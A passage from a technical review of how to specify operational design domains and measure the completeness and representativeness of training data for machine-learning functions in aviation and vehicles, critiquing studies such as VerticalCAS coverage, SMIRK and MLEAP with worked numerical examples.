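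| Feasible corner case: limits meet at a point inside the intended function | Mach 0.4 at 0 ft | Show that the model behaves correctly | As for edge cases |
| Infeasible corner case: limits meet at a point outside the intended function | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where there are no runways | Keep out of training | Filter the input or send it to another function |
| Outlier: outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at −1,300 ft | Keep out of training; analyse in case the ODD is too small | Filter the input or send it to another function |
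| Inlier: an error that looks valid | Mach 0.35 at 2,000 ft, recorded after a scaling error at 20,000 ft | Catch during data preparation | Cross-check against a dissimilar source |
| Novelty: inside the ODD only because a parameter is missing | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft, in warmer air than the training data | Find the missing parameter | Check that outputs stay in range, which may catch some effects |

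These definitions are based on position, whereas EASA's definitions of edge and corner cases are based on rarity, so a condition can meet one set of definitions but not the other. For example, every take-off starts at Mach 0, so one edge of this ODD is also among its most common conditions. The paper also defines corner cases loosely, as having at least one parameter at its limit, which would include every edge case. Since the examples all lie where two limits meet, "two or more" is the sensible reading.

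A data point's category also depends on the ODD. A take-off at Mach 0.4 from 1,300 feet below sea level is an outlier for the model but a feasible corner case for the constituent that contains the model. Narrowing the model's ODD makes its data more complete, but another part of the constituent must then handle take-offs from low-lying airports. A coverage claim should therefore specify the level it applies to.

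An outlier can also reveal a mistake in the ODD. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the developer never intended the function for cargo aircraft, the records of those take-offs are true outliers. Otherwise a requirement is missing, and the ODD should extend to about Mach 0.5.

The novelty in the table occurs because the ODD has no parameter for air temperature. Temperature changes the Mach number that corresponds to a given airspeed, so the model gives a response that would suit Mach 0.225. The paper asks developers to keep such points out of the training data, but developers can't recognise them. A monitor can't detect them either, because any feature it could use to do so would already be a parameter. The main defence is to search thoroughly for parameters at the start.

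### Deriving the ODD from recorded data

Experts may be unable to write down every dependence between parameters, particularly where weather is involved. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, propose to work backwards from records of operation. Their method has five steps:

1. Label the records as inside or outside the ODD, set some of the inside records aside, and merge duplicates among the rest.
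2. Place a bell-shaped function, called a kernel, on each remaining inside record. Its value is 1 at the record and falls towards 0 with distance. Records with close neighbours get wider kernels and isolated records get narrower ones.
3. Combine the kernels into one score, the affinity, for any point in the parameter space.
4. Shrink the most influential kernels until every record labelled as outside has an affinity below a chosen limit.
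5. Use the records set aside to choose a threshold that would wrongly exclude no more than, say, 10% of future inside records. A point belongs to the ODD if its affinity reaches the threshold.

If *d* is a point's distance from a record, measured in kernel widths, that record contributes *a* = exp(−*d*²/2). The point's affinity is 1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂)…(1 − *a*ₙ), where *n* is the number of records. A point one width from a single record has an affinity of 0.61, and a point one width from each of two records has an affinity of 0.85. Neighbouring records therefore raise affinity together, and the ODD covers the gaps between records where data are dense.

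Unlike a table of ranges, this kernel method can follow curved boundaries and leave holes. Christensen and colleagues compared it with the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains all the records. In one experiment, they removed a region from the vertical collision-avoidance ODD and tested points from that region. The convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of the points. The kernel method wrongly accepted 4.2%, or 0.55% when it was given the region's records as examples to exclude.

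The main test used 622,110 recorded states for the vertical function and 385,925 for the horizontal one. Because the true ODDs were known, Christensen and colleagues could check each derived ODD against the true one using a million sample points. More than 99% of the points that the method accepted lay inside the true ODD. Accepting every point would have given 79% for the vertical function and 74% for the horizontal one. But at the calibrated thresholds, the method accepted only 59% of the points inside the true vertical ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal one. The recorded states did not cover large parts of either domain. Half of the sample points lay close to recorded states, so these percentages probably overstate the method's performance.

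The shape can also depend heavily on settings unrelated to safety. In a sparse test with five parameters and a fixed threshold, overlap with the true domain never exceeded 3% under the default rule for kernel widths, but reached 59% with narrower kernels.

If a developer derives the domain from the data, measuring how well the data cover that domain is circular. Without an independent ODD for the vertical function, the developer could have reported almost complete coverage of the derived domain, and nobody could have told from that figure that the domain left out 41% of the test points. The calibration in step 5 doesn't help, because it assumes that future inputs resemble the recorded ones. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the ODD includes unsafe conditions that appear in the records and omits valid conditions that don't. They present the method as a way to support expert knowledge,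 not replace it.

*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, which all four of them also worked on, recommends exploring existing data to find new attributes but warns against merely generating an ODD from that data. It also describes EASA's guidance as unclear on whether an applicant may specify the ODD from collected data. Until EASA settles this, it is probably safest to use a derived domain as a comparison with the expert ODD. The developer needs more data wherever the expert ODD extends beyond the derived domain. If the records extend beyond the expert ODD, as with the cargo aircraft, the experts may have missed something.

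### From safety requirement to data set: SMIRK

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson et al., 2022) presents a complete AMLAS safety case for SMIRK, an emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK's ODD is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

The top requirement is that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A hazard analysis identified two ways it could fail, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else. The learned component therefore has to identify pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and to reject input unlike its training data. It also has to meet numerical limits, such as missing no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Borg and colleagues derived 20 data requirements from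 these requirements, grouped them under AMLAS's four data properties, and recorded the links between the two sets in a matrix. For instance, the 7% limit led to a requirement for images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD.

Scripts then generated the data. Eight pedestrian figures each appear in 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. In most of these, the figure crosses the road at one of four speeds and one of seven angles, from one of ten starting distances. Another 100 scenarios contain a basic shape, such as a cone, instead of a pedestrian.

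| Data requirement | How the team checked it | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| "all distances to crossing pedestrians from 10 m up to 100 m" | Plotted the distances in the data | None apparent |
| "from standing still up to running at 15km/h" | Plotted the proportions of the boxes around pedestrians, as a sign of varied limb movement | Nobody stands still |
| "all types of pedestrians according to the demographics of the ODD" | Relied on the scripts, which fix the mix of figures | Children and road workers appear only in the verification data |
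| "different levels of occlusion" | Relied on the scripts; tested partly visible pedestrians separately | Only the edge of the image ever hides anyone |
| "AI fairness with respect to gender" | Compared the mix with Swedish figures on pedestrian accidents and deaths | All children are boys and all road workers are men |
| "the effects of identified system failure modes" | Described no check | The scripts vary no sensor fault |

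The scripts use speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres per second, and in both test sets the walking and running images add up exactly to the total number of pedestrian images, so neither set includes standing pedestrians. A simple count of images by speed would have revealed this, but a check of box proportions could not. The omission may have done little harm, since the system tests did include a few stationary pedestrians and SMIRK braked for them, but the safety case still reports its data as valid with a data requirement unmet.

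The model missed 169 of the 778 partly visible pedestrians in the internal test data, or 22%, and these made up most of its 191 misses. It still easily met the 7% limit overall because such images were rare. It would have failed if the team had applied the limit to this group separately.

Each figure appears in only one of the three data sets, because images of the same figure were so alike. The data are therefore complete only across all three sets combined, whereas EASA wants completeness considered in each one. The training data contained no children, but the model still detected 99.4% of children within 80 metres. This is encouraging, although a single figure represents all children.

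Borg and colleagues took the ODD's demographics from the simulator's catalogue of figures, which creates a circularity similar to that of deriving a domain from data. The catalogue has no girls and no female road workers, so the ODD has none either, and their absence can't count as a gap in the data. People sitting or lying on the road are also missing, because the robustness requirements cover only upright poses.

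Borg and colleagues consider simulated data particularly weak in varied negative examples, meaning things that are not pedestrians. A camera on a real road records animals, signs and shadows without anyone planning it, whereas the simulator shows only what a script adds, and its background barely changes apart from the clouds. One data requirement asks for both positive and negative examples, but the team included it mainly to match earlier work and to avoid questions from assessors, and the matrix omits it. In the internal tests, the model alone produced about four times as many false detections as allowed, and it met the limit only with a separate anomaly detector. The radar data were also simplified, with all pedestrians sharing one signature and all shapes sharing another.

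### Which variables, how finely, and who reviews them

The choice of variables probably has the largest effect. For the horizontal collision-avoidance function, the MLEAP project's ODD has six attributes, while the one for PYCASX has 16 by its developers' count. Only the PYCASX ODD restricts the other aircraft to aeroplanes. Under the MLEAP ODD, the coverage figure would be the same whether or not a data set included helicopters.

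A longer list isn't automatically better, since each new variable multiplies the combinations to cover. Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, suggest that for a lane-detection function, road surface quality belongs on the list but air temperature may not. Temperature did matter to the LED classifier described earlier, so whether to include it depends on the function. Shahbeigi and colleagues recommend keeping excluded attributes in the ODD with a tag, so that a reviewer can see what the team considered and rejected. They also start with one simple scenario, such as driving in sunshine, and add variations until the combined scenarios cover everything relevant, which may reveal new attributes.

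Finer descriptions also require more scenarios. For each figure and crossing direction, SMIRK needs 4 × 7 × 10 = 280 scenarios, and three levels of daylight would raise that to 840. Coarser values require fewer scenarios but hide differences, as when one boy represents all children. Shahbeigi and colleagues want machine-learning engineers, safety experts and domain specialists to choose the attributes and their level of detail together, because a safety expert may not know which details a model is sensitive to, and an engineer may not know which ones lead to harm.

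Review can substantially change the list of requirements. For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues held formal inspections in which each reviewer first read the document alone, from an assigned perspective. One inspection added two robustness requirements, that the component identify pedestrians of any size and that it identify pedestrians of any appearance. These additions gave more reason to ask for images of children.

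Separate readings also allow a rough estimate of how many problems every reviewer missed. Borg and colleagues used a technique called capture-recapture for this. If one reviewer finds ten problems, another finds eight, and four are the same, the simplest version of the method estimates 10 × 8 ÷ 4 = 20 problems in total. The two have found 14 between them, so about six remain. The estimate is too low when reviewers tend to miss the same problems. SMIRK's reviewers all worked in automotive research and development at the organisations that ran the project. A developer of an aircraft function would benefit from including a pilot or a maintenance engineer from outside the team.

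## Measuring completeness

With an ODD divided into bins and a set of data requirements in hand, a developer can measure completeness by counting. The basic measure is:

coverage = required bins that hold enough samples ÷ all required bins

The 1,000 routine drone landings in the earlier example include all three surfaces, so their coverage is 100% if one landing per surface is enough. If each surface needs 50 landings, coverage is 67%, because only ten landings were on snow.

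The number of bins multiplies with every parameter. The table assumes ten intervals per parameter.

| Parameters | Bins in the full grid | Combinations of two parameters' intervals | Combinations of three parameters' intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 300 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 4,500 | 120,000 |
| 16 | 10 million billion | 12,000 | 560,000 |

Putting one sample in each bin of the ten-parameter grid would take 317 years at one sample a second. Ten parameters is not many, since the ODD for the horizontal function of PYCASX has 16.

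Counting each parameter separately avoids this explosion but gives little information about combinations. Ten samples along the diagonal of a 10 × 10 grid fill every interval of both parameters but leave 90 of the 100 bins empty. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) counts this way for 1.97 million rows of simulated encounters, and reports coverage of 89.65% for relative altitude, 64.35% for the ownship's vertical rate and 100% for time to closest approach. The same group's separate VerticalCAS completeness study counted combinations for the same number of rows and found 2.62% coverage. The two studies use different ranges and bins, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but most of the gap surely comes from counting combinations. The figures of 89.65% and 64.35% also need explaining,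 because 100 bins per parameter can only give whole percentages.

### Combinations of two or three parameters

The usual way to keep the number of combinations manageable is to count combinations of only a few parameters at a time. Pairwise, or 2-way, coverage is the share of all possible pairs of values from two different parameters that appear in the data. Higher-order coverage is the same measure for combinations of three or more parameters. Suppose the landing detector's ODD had three parameters with two values each, and the developer recorded four landings.

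| Landing | Surface | Wind | Load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grass | Calm | Empty |
| 2 | Grass | Strong | Full |
| 3 | Snow | Calm | Full |
| 4 | Snow | Strong | Empty |

These landings include all 12 pairs of values, so pairwise coverage is 100%. They include only four of the eight combinations of all three parameters, so 3-way coverage is 50%. For example, the drone has never landed on snow in a strong wind with a full load.

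Without the fourth landing, each pair of parameters would have three of its four combinations, and the data would cover nine of the 12 pairs of values, or 75%. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, also use a stricter figure, the share of parameter pairs for which every combination is present. The three remaining landings would score 0% on that figure. If a developer reports "pairwise coverage" without saying which figure it is, the reader can't tell which one is meant.

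The measure is most useful when the full grid is too large to test. Kuhn and colleagues developed it to analyse a set of 7,489 tests for spacecraft software with 82 variables, most with two possible values. The full grid has about 2 × 10²⁵ combinations, so the tests covered almost none of it. But they included every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, although nobody had designed them to.

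Pairwise coverage is good evidence only if failures depend on few parameters at once. There is evidence that they do in ordinary software. Dark Reading's *NIST Offers Improved Software Testing* describes studies from 1999 to 2004 by NIST, the US standards institute, in which one or two parameters caused most of the failures and progressively fewer failures involved three or more. Kuhn, in an earlier talk also called *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, gives an example from a study that included medical device recalls. Testing every pair of values would have caught this failure, which occurred when the altitude adjustment was 0 metres and the flow was below 2.2 litres per minute.

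In code, a fault like this typically occurs in a branch whose condition uses the two variables, and programmers seldom write conditions that use many. A neural network contains no such conditions. Each unit in the first layer of a VerticalCAS network adds up all the inputs, so there is no comparable reason to expect the network's errors to depend on only two of them. Whether two aircraft are about to collide also depends on more than two parameters, namely their relative altitude, both vertical rates and the time left.

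The bins that Stefani and colleagues chose for VerticalCAS produce 19,280 pairs of intervals. About 6,000 well-chosen samples could cover them all while occupying 0.01% of the full grid. In objective LM-16, EASA asks for coverage of pairs, so a developer could plausibly claim to meet it with those samples. For a collision-avoidance function, 3-way or 4-way coverage would be much more convincing.

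Combination counts have uses in machine learning that don't depend on this assumption. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Cody, Lanus and colleagues, 2022) used them to select test sets of handwritten digits that stress classifiers. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning* (Lanus, Freeman and colleagues) compares two data sets by the combinations they contain. A developer could use such a comparison to list every combination that appears in records from a new airport but not in the training data, without having to fill a grid.

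### Every combination: the VerticalCAS study

In their completeness study, Stefani and colleagues take the harder route and require at least one record for every combination of all the parameters. They make this affordable by shrinking the grid before they count:

1. Merge parameters that describe much the same thing, such as the type and intensity of precipitation. VerticalCAS has too few parameters to need this.
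2. Work out which parameters depend on each other, and whether the relationship follows from physics or has to be estimated from data.
3. Turn these relationships into rules that remove impossible or harmless combinations.
4. Divide the ranges into bins, with finer bins where a parameter matters more to safety. For VerticalCAS, they assume that criticality is constant across each range and use equal bins.
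5. Count the combinations that contain at least one record, list the missing ones, run new scenarios to fill them, and count again.

The second step's distinction between impossible and unlikely combinations determines what a developer may remove. If records suggest that steep climbs are rare at some altitude, that combination is unlikely but still possible, and Stefani and colleagues would remove it only with the certification authority's agreement.

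For VerticalCAS, a bin spans 30 feet of relative altitude, 200 feet per minute of vertical rate and one second of time.

| Step | Effect on the grid | Combinations left |
|---|---|---|
| Start with all five parameters | 100 altitudes × 32 ownship rates × 32 intruder rates × 60 times × 9 previous advisories | 55,296,000 |
| Ignore the previous advisory | Divides the total by 9 | 6,144,000 |
| Fix the intruder's vertical rate | Divides the total by 32 | 192,000 |
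| Remove altitudes too distant for a collision | Removes about 20% | 152,832 |
| Remove encounters in which the aircraft are diverging | Halves the total | 76,416 |

The altitude rule depends on how fast the aircraft can approach each other vertically. If the intruder flies level, the gap closes no faster than the ownship's maximum climb or descent rate of 3,200 feet per minute, or 53.3 feet per second. A near collision in *t* seconds is therefore possible only if the relative altitude is no more than 100 + 53.3*t* feet, where 100 feet is the near-collision threshold. The rule keeps relative altitudes of up to 633 feet at ten seconds, and the whole 1,500-foot range from about 26 seconds.

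The last rule removes encounters in which the ownship is below the intruder and descending, or above it and climbing.

The 1.97 million recorded rows fall into 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36%, and into 2,001 of the final 76,416, or 2.62%. Coverage went down because the two rules removed 69% of the occupied combinations. This is probably because the ownship in the simulations began its avoidance manoeuvre about 30 seconds before the closest approach, and a successful manoeuvre makes the aircraft diverge.

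The data set had more than enough rows to cover every combination. If its 1.97 million rows had been spread at random across the 76,416 combinations, each would hold about 26, and almost certainly none would be empty. Instead, the simulations repeated a few patterns, with the ownship settling at the vertical rates that the advisories call for. Some rows also describe the period after the closest approach, which lies outside the ODD. The size of a data set is therefore very weak evidence of its completeness.

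Stefani and colleagues did not design these simulations for coverage, so the low figure is not a criticism of VerticalCAS. The list of 74,415 missing combinations is more useful to a developer than the percentage, because the developer can turn each one into a new scenario. A single encounter passes through dozens of combinations before the closest approach, so covering them all would take far fewer than 74,415 runs.

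### What the reduction leaves out

Stefani and colleagues say that their method discards no safety-relevant combination when it cuts 192,000 combinations to 76,416, a reduction of roughly 60%. Two earlier simplifications had already removed 99.7% of the original grid, so the claim has to be tested against those as well.

The intruder's vertical rate matters most. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the altitude gap can close at 106.7 feet per second, and the altitude rule has to keep the whole range from about 13 seconds instead of 26. For example, an intruder might be 1,000 feet above the ownship ten seconds before the closest approach, descending at full rate while the ownship climbs at full rate. They reach the same altitude in 9.4 seconds, but the level-intruder rule removes this encounter because 1,000 feet is more than 633. Stefani and colleagues anticipate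 this problem and say that the rule should use the sum of both maximum rates if the intruder may manoeuvre vertically.

The diverging rule also fails, but they give no such correction for it. For example, an intruder might be 500 feet above the ownship and descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the ownship descends at 1,000. The rule counts the aircraft as diverging because the ownship is below and descending, but the intruder is catching up at 2,000 feet per minute and will be within 100 feet in 12 seconds. The ownship's vertical rate shows whether the aircraft are diverging only if the intruder flies level. Otherwise the rule needs the relative vertical rate.

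Restoring the intruder's 32 vertical rates and correcting both rules would leave about 2.8 million combinations to cover. The recorded data could cover at most 6,455 of them, or about 0.2%, because the intruder never climbs or descends in the simulations.

Even with a level intruder, the diverging rule works only if the function gives sensible advice. An ownship 200 feet below the intruder and descending slowly is in no danger unless the function wrongly tells it to climb. Tests confined to converging aircraft would never reveal that error. The altitude rule avoids this problem because it allows for the ownship's maximum vertical rate in either direction. But it depends on that maximum being right, and Julian and Kochenderfer allowed rates of up to 6,000 feet per minute in the original table.

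Stefani and colleagues ignore the previous advisory because it serves to keep advice consistent from one second to the next and doesn't describe the positions or movements of the aircraft. But Julian and Kochenderfer trained a separate network for each previous advisory. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes the same division into nine networks, each of which also takes the intruder's vertical rate as an input. A combination can therefore count as covered when only one of the nine networks has processed it. The correct advice for that combination can also differ between networks, because the penalties used to compute the table discourage reversing an earlier advisory.

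The differences matter for safety too. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) proved the networks in a vertical collision-avoidance benchmark safe for unlimited time in some scenarios and found regions of unsafe behaviour in others. For a level intruder, counting each network separately would raise the total from 76,416 combinations to 687,744, which is still few enough to simulate. The extra simulation would be reasonable because it would show that the tests had exercised all nine networks.

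### Hulls, spheres and densities

Some coverage measures use sample positions directly, without bins. Hirschle and colleagues (2024), whose work Stefani and colleagues summarise, examined the following three.

| Measure | What it calculates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | The share of the ODD inside the smallest shape without dents that contains every sample | Ignores gaps between samples; becomes hard to compute with many parameters |
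| Spheres around samples | The volume of the spheres as a share of the ODD | Depends heavily on the radius; can exceed 100% |
| Kernel density | A smooth estimate of how densely the samples lie around each point | Needs a kernel width and a limit below which density counts as too low |

The first two measures can be badly misleading, as a square ODD measuring 10 by 10 shows. Four samples, one at each corner, have a convex hull that fills the square, so coverage is 100% even though there are no samples in the middle. Adding more samples doesn't change that figure. With circles in place of spheres, a single sample at the centre gives coverage of 3% if the radius is 1 and 113% if it is 6. The larger circle extends beyond the sides of the square but misses its corners.

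Hirschle and colleagues proposed kernel density as the more promising measure because it handles many parameters better and shows where data are sparse. Christensen and colleagues' work on deriving an ODD from records gives this proposal some indirect support. In two-dimensional tests with 1,000 records, their own kernel method performed almost as well as the strongest alternative and far better than the convex hull on domains with dents.

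Spheres and kernel density both depend on distances between encounters, so the developer has to decide how many feet of altitude count as much as one second of time. A different choice gives a different coverage figure. Bins and convex hulls mostly avoid this problem. Density also has no natural pass mark. It is probably most useful for deciding where to collect data next, with a bin count as the evidence of completeness.

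### Subspaces and micro-ODDs

Dividing the ODD into fewer, larger parts that are meaningful to engineers also keeps the count manageable. EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace did this in a 2023 report on formal methods, which EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* introduces. Their example is a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment, for use in ground maintenance.

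Stefani and colleagues describe a check in which a developer divides the ODD into subspaces and verifies that each contains enough examples. They demonstrate it on combinations of mission pattern and operating environment and judge the result by looking at a plot. They don't specify how finely to divide the ODD. A plot may well be adequate for a handful of categories, but nobody can inspect 76,416 combinations by eye.

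The report also suggests Latin hypercube sampling, which chooses samples so that each interval of each parameter occurs exactly once. With two parameters, each divided into 100 intervals, 100 samples cover every interval of each parameter but only 1% of the 10,000 combinations. The method is a sensible way to spread a small number of samples, but it can't show that every combination is present.

*Incremental Validation of Automated Driving Functions using Generic Volumes* (Schäfer and Cichon, 2025) divides an ODD into micro-ODDs, each small enough to test thoroughly. The paper applies the idea to an automated shunting locomotive in a simulation of the Munich North yard, in clear weather around midday. Four micro-ODDs cover successive stretches of one route, and each adds a new feature, such as another track branching off.

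They also replace the usual list of possible obstacles with plain cubes. A list can always omit an obstacle, such as a shopping trolley left on the track, but a range of sizes can be covered. Eight arrangements, each tested with no cube and with cubes of six sizes from 0.5 to 3 metres, gave 56 test runs. The system reliably detected cubes smaller than 2 metres, became unreliable at about 2 metres and missed the largest. Most engineers would have expected the smallest cube to be the hardest to detect, and testing only that size would have missed the fault. The runs also showed that the map was so coarse that the locomotive stopped for obstacles on the neighbouring track, and that the system had no function for stopping at its destination when the track was empty.

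Cubes suit this locomotive because its obstacle detection groups laser measurements into clusters without identifying the objects. A learned camera function may respond to colour, texture and shape, so success with cubes would be weak evidence that it can detect people or animals. A complete argument also needs evidence that the micro-ODDs together make up the whole ODD. Four sunny stretches of track represent a small part of a shunting yard's operation, and Schäfer and Cichon present them as a starting point.

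### Images and speech

All these measures need parameters, and images don't come with useful ones. Pixels are unsuitable as parameters. An image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so dividing each pixel's range into just "dark" and "light" would create about 10²³⁶ bins, nearly all containing meaningless noise.

Developers can instead describe what the image shows. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* models the environment using features that matter to the task, then uses combinations of those features to find where data are missing. The features are ODD parameters, so the developer can count bins as before. However, every image must be labelled, and the count leaves out any feature that nobody thought to label.

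Alternatively, a model can supply the parameters. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks* (Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, 2024) applies combination testing to the internal variables from which a generative model produces images. The resulting tests had more varied features than those of existing methods, and the method was better at producing rare inputs that reveal faults. This makes it attractive for finding faults, but it provides weak evidence of completeness because the variables come from the data that trained the generative model. There is no reason to expect a bin for snow, for example, if those data contain none.

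### What MLEAP tried

The broadest comparison of methods comes from MLEAP, the research project on which EASA based much of its advice about completeness. It had three aviation use cases: transcribing air traffic controllers' speech, finding dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, and ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. According to slides that EASA (2024) published for a meeting with industry, the project's consortium found more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing. Many had to be adapted or rebuilt first, and the consortium tried several only on simpler public data sets.

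| Method | Tried on | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis, which plots data along the directions in which they vary most | ACAS Xu; aircraft damage | Showed patterns and imbalance, but needs interpretation |
| Graph-based search for missing combinations | Mostly small public data sets | Useful for a few categorical parameters; depends on the minimum count chosen |
| Entropy, a measure of how much information an image holds | Aircraft damage | Coarse; a class may stand out only because it is harder |
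| Similarity between embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents its inputs | Speech, but not the aviation use case | None of the four types tested captured meaning |
| Cleanlab, an open-source tool for checking data | Handwritten digits; aircraft damage | Found suspect images, but can't replace human examination |
| Neuron coverage | Aircraft damage | Extra images made by altering existing ones produced no new trends |
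| Measures of the model's feature space | Handwritten digits; aircraft damage | Worked better on digits than on damage |
| Completeness ratios | No aviation use case | Measure things such as missing values in a table |
| Risk-based review | Not tied to one kind of data | Easy to apply, but relies heavily on experts |

ACAS Xu offered a rare chance to check a method against a known answer, because its data come from the tables that define the system's behaviour and the consortium could therefore treat them as complete. The consortium had expected complete and representative data to produce an even scatter of points, but the plot showed regular patterns and a strong imbalance between manoeuvres. An uneven plot therefore does not prove that data are incomplete, and an even plot would be hard to interpret as proof that they are complete.

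The results for aircraft damage are also open to question. After the consortium added altered copies of existing photographs, the points in the plot were closer together but covered a smaller area. The consortium interpreted the higher density as greater completeness and the smaller area as lower representativeness. By EASA's definition, however, data become more complete only by covering more of the ODD, not by packing more points into the same area. The neuron coverage results support this objection, since the consortium concluded that the model had learned nothing from the added images.

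Simple counts revealed some of the clearest gaps. There were 3,659 photographs of dents for training, 1,044 for validation and 522 for testing, but only 28, six and three of lightning strikes. With three test images, accuracy on lightning strikes can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so the test can't show whether the system meets its 95% target for that kind of damage. Cleanlab correctly reported that none of the three was blurred, dark or duplicated, but good image quality doesn't make up for having so few images.

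Labels were also more informative for speech. The transcription system has to work with French and Chinese accents. Of the five collections of recordings the consortium lists, only Airbus's own includes Chinese accents, which a developer can see from a table of accents. The embeddings could not have shown whether the recordings cover the instructions controllers give, because none captured what the speakers meant.

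The name "completeness ratio" can be misleading, because one of these ratios is only the share of records with no missing values. A table of a million landings on dry grass, with every field filled in, would score 100% on that ratio without including a single landing on snow. A supplier who describes data as "complete" may mean only that no values are missing.

EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, which presents the consortium's views and not the agency's, recommends no single method. In two years of work, with a budget of nearly €1.5 million, the consortium identified more than 15 factors that influence completeness and representativeness, such as technical requirements and development processes, but no method it tested could isolate even a subset of them. The consortium calls all the methods "fuzzy" and says their results need rigorous expert analysis.

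The consortium recommends that developers use the ODD to specify the data before collecting them, and then use the trained model's behaviour to find weaknesses and improve the data. For the damage detector, this could mean labelling each photograph by type of damage, lighting, blur and whether it was taken indoors or outdoors, and counting the combinations. After training, the team would study the photographs that the model gets wrong. If many show damage near rows of rivets, for example, the team should add that feature to the ODD and count again, even though the coverage figure will probably fall.

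## Measuring representativeness

A bin count shows which conditions a data set contains, but not whether they appear in the right proportions. To check the proportions, a developer needs to compare the data with a target distribution. The comparison takes only a few lines of code, but finding a target that an assessor will believe is much harder.

### Choosing the target distribution

In their study of representativeness, Stefani and colleagues rank the sources a developer can use to define the distribution of each ODD parameter. The developer uses real-world records if representative ones exist. If not, the developer tries a reference simulation, then a physical argument for a standard shape such as a uniform or normal distribution, and then expert knowledge or an existing standard. If none of these is available, the parameter stays undefined until someone investigates it further. In every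 case, the developer documents the source and the reasons for using it.

Credibility generally falls with each step, though even recorded operations have weaknesses. They have to come from the airspace and aircraft that the function will serve. They also have to be separate from the records used to build the data set, or the comparison is circular. Records of close encounters reflect how today's pilots and collision-avoidance equipment react, and a new function would change those reactions. A simulation reproduces whatever frequencies its designers gave it. If the same simulator produced the data set, a good match shows little more than that the simulator is consistent.

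Physical arguments are easy to check but may not be about operation. Stefani and colleagues assume a uniform distribution for time to closest approach, because in steady flight it falls by one second every second. Recording at a fixed rate from 55 seconds down to zero therefore gives about the same number of rows in each interval. This would be equally true of a completely unrealistic set of encounters.

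Expert judgement is always available and is the hardest source to challenge. For the ownship's vertical rate, Stefani and colleagues choose a normal distribution because aircraft mostly fly at stable rates and seldom at extreme ones. That supports a peak in the middle but doesn't establish how wide it should be, and the width can determine the result.

*Does the dataset meet your expectations?* (2020) accepts that the true distribution may be unknowable and uses an explicit declaration of what engineers expect the data to cover as the target. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats the target as uncertain and compares 1,600 generated driving scenarios with a range of possible operational distributions, inferred from limited operational samples and prior assumptions. A developer with only an expert's guess at the target could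 approximate this by reporting the result for several plausible targets.

### Three measures

Suppose a parameter has *k* bins and the data set has *n* samples. The target gives bin *i* a share *pᵢ*, so the developer expects *n·pᵢ* samples there and finds *Oᵢ*, which is a share *qᵢ* of the data. The three measures are:

- chi-squared: χ² = Σ (*Oᵢ* − *n·pᵢ*)² / (*n·pᵢ*)
- Kullback-Leibler divergence: *D* = Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *qᵢ*)
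- Cramér's V: *V* = √(χ² / *n*)

All three are zero when the data match the target exactly. The drone operator from the earlier example expects 90% of landings to be on grass, 9% on gravel and 1% on snow. A set of 1,000 landings might compare with that target as follows.

| Surface | Expected | Found | Contribution to χ² | Contribution to *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 900 | 890 | 0.11 | 0.0101 |
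| Gravel | 90 | 98 | 0.71 | −0.0077 |
| Snow | 10 | 12 | 0.40 | −0.0018 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.22 | 0.0006 |

Cramér's V is √(1.22 / 1,000), or 0.035.

Chi-squared is the basis of a significance test, which EASA's *Concept Paper* lists among the options for parameters such as altitude. The test checks whether random sampling from the target could plausibly have produced a difference this large. With *k* − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, chi-squared exceeds 5.99 in only 5% of random samples, so by convention the developer rejects the match above that limit. These landings have a chi-squared of 1.22, well below the limit, so they pass.

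EASA sets no limits for the other two measures, so Stefani and colleagues propose their own.

| Rating | *D* | *V* |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | below 0.05 | below 0.10 |
| Good | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| Moderate | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.30 |
| Poor | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.40 |
| Fail | 0.50 or more | 0.40 or more |

They present these bands as engineering guidance, not regulatory limits. They adapt the bands for *V* from the statistician Jacob Cohen's conventions for small and large effects.

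The width of an expert's target can change which of these bands a data set falls into. Suppose that relative altitudes in a data set follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 500 feet. *D* is 0.04 (excellent) if the target is normal with a standard deviation of 600 feet, but 0.81 (a fail) if the target's standard deviation is 1,000 feet.

### Why very large data sets fail the significance test

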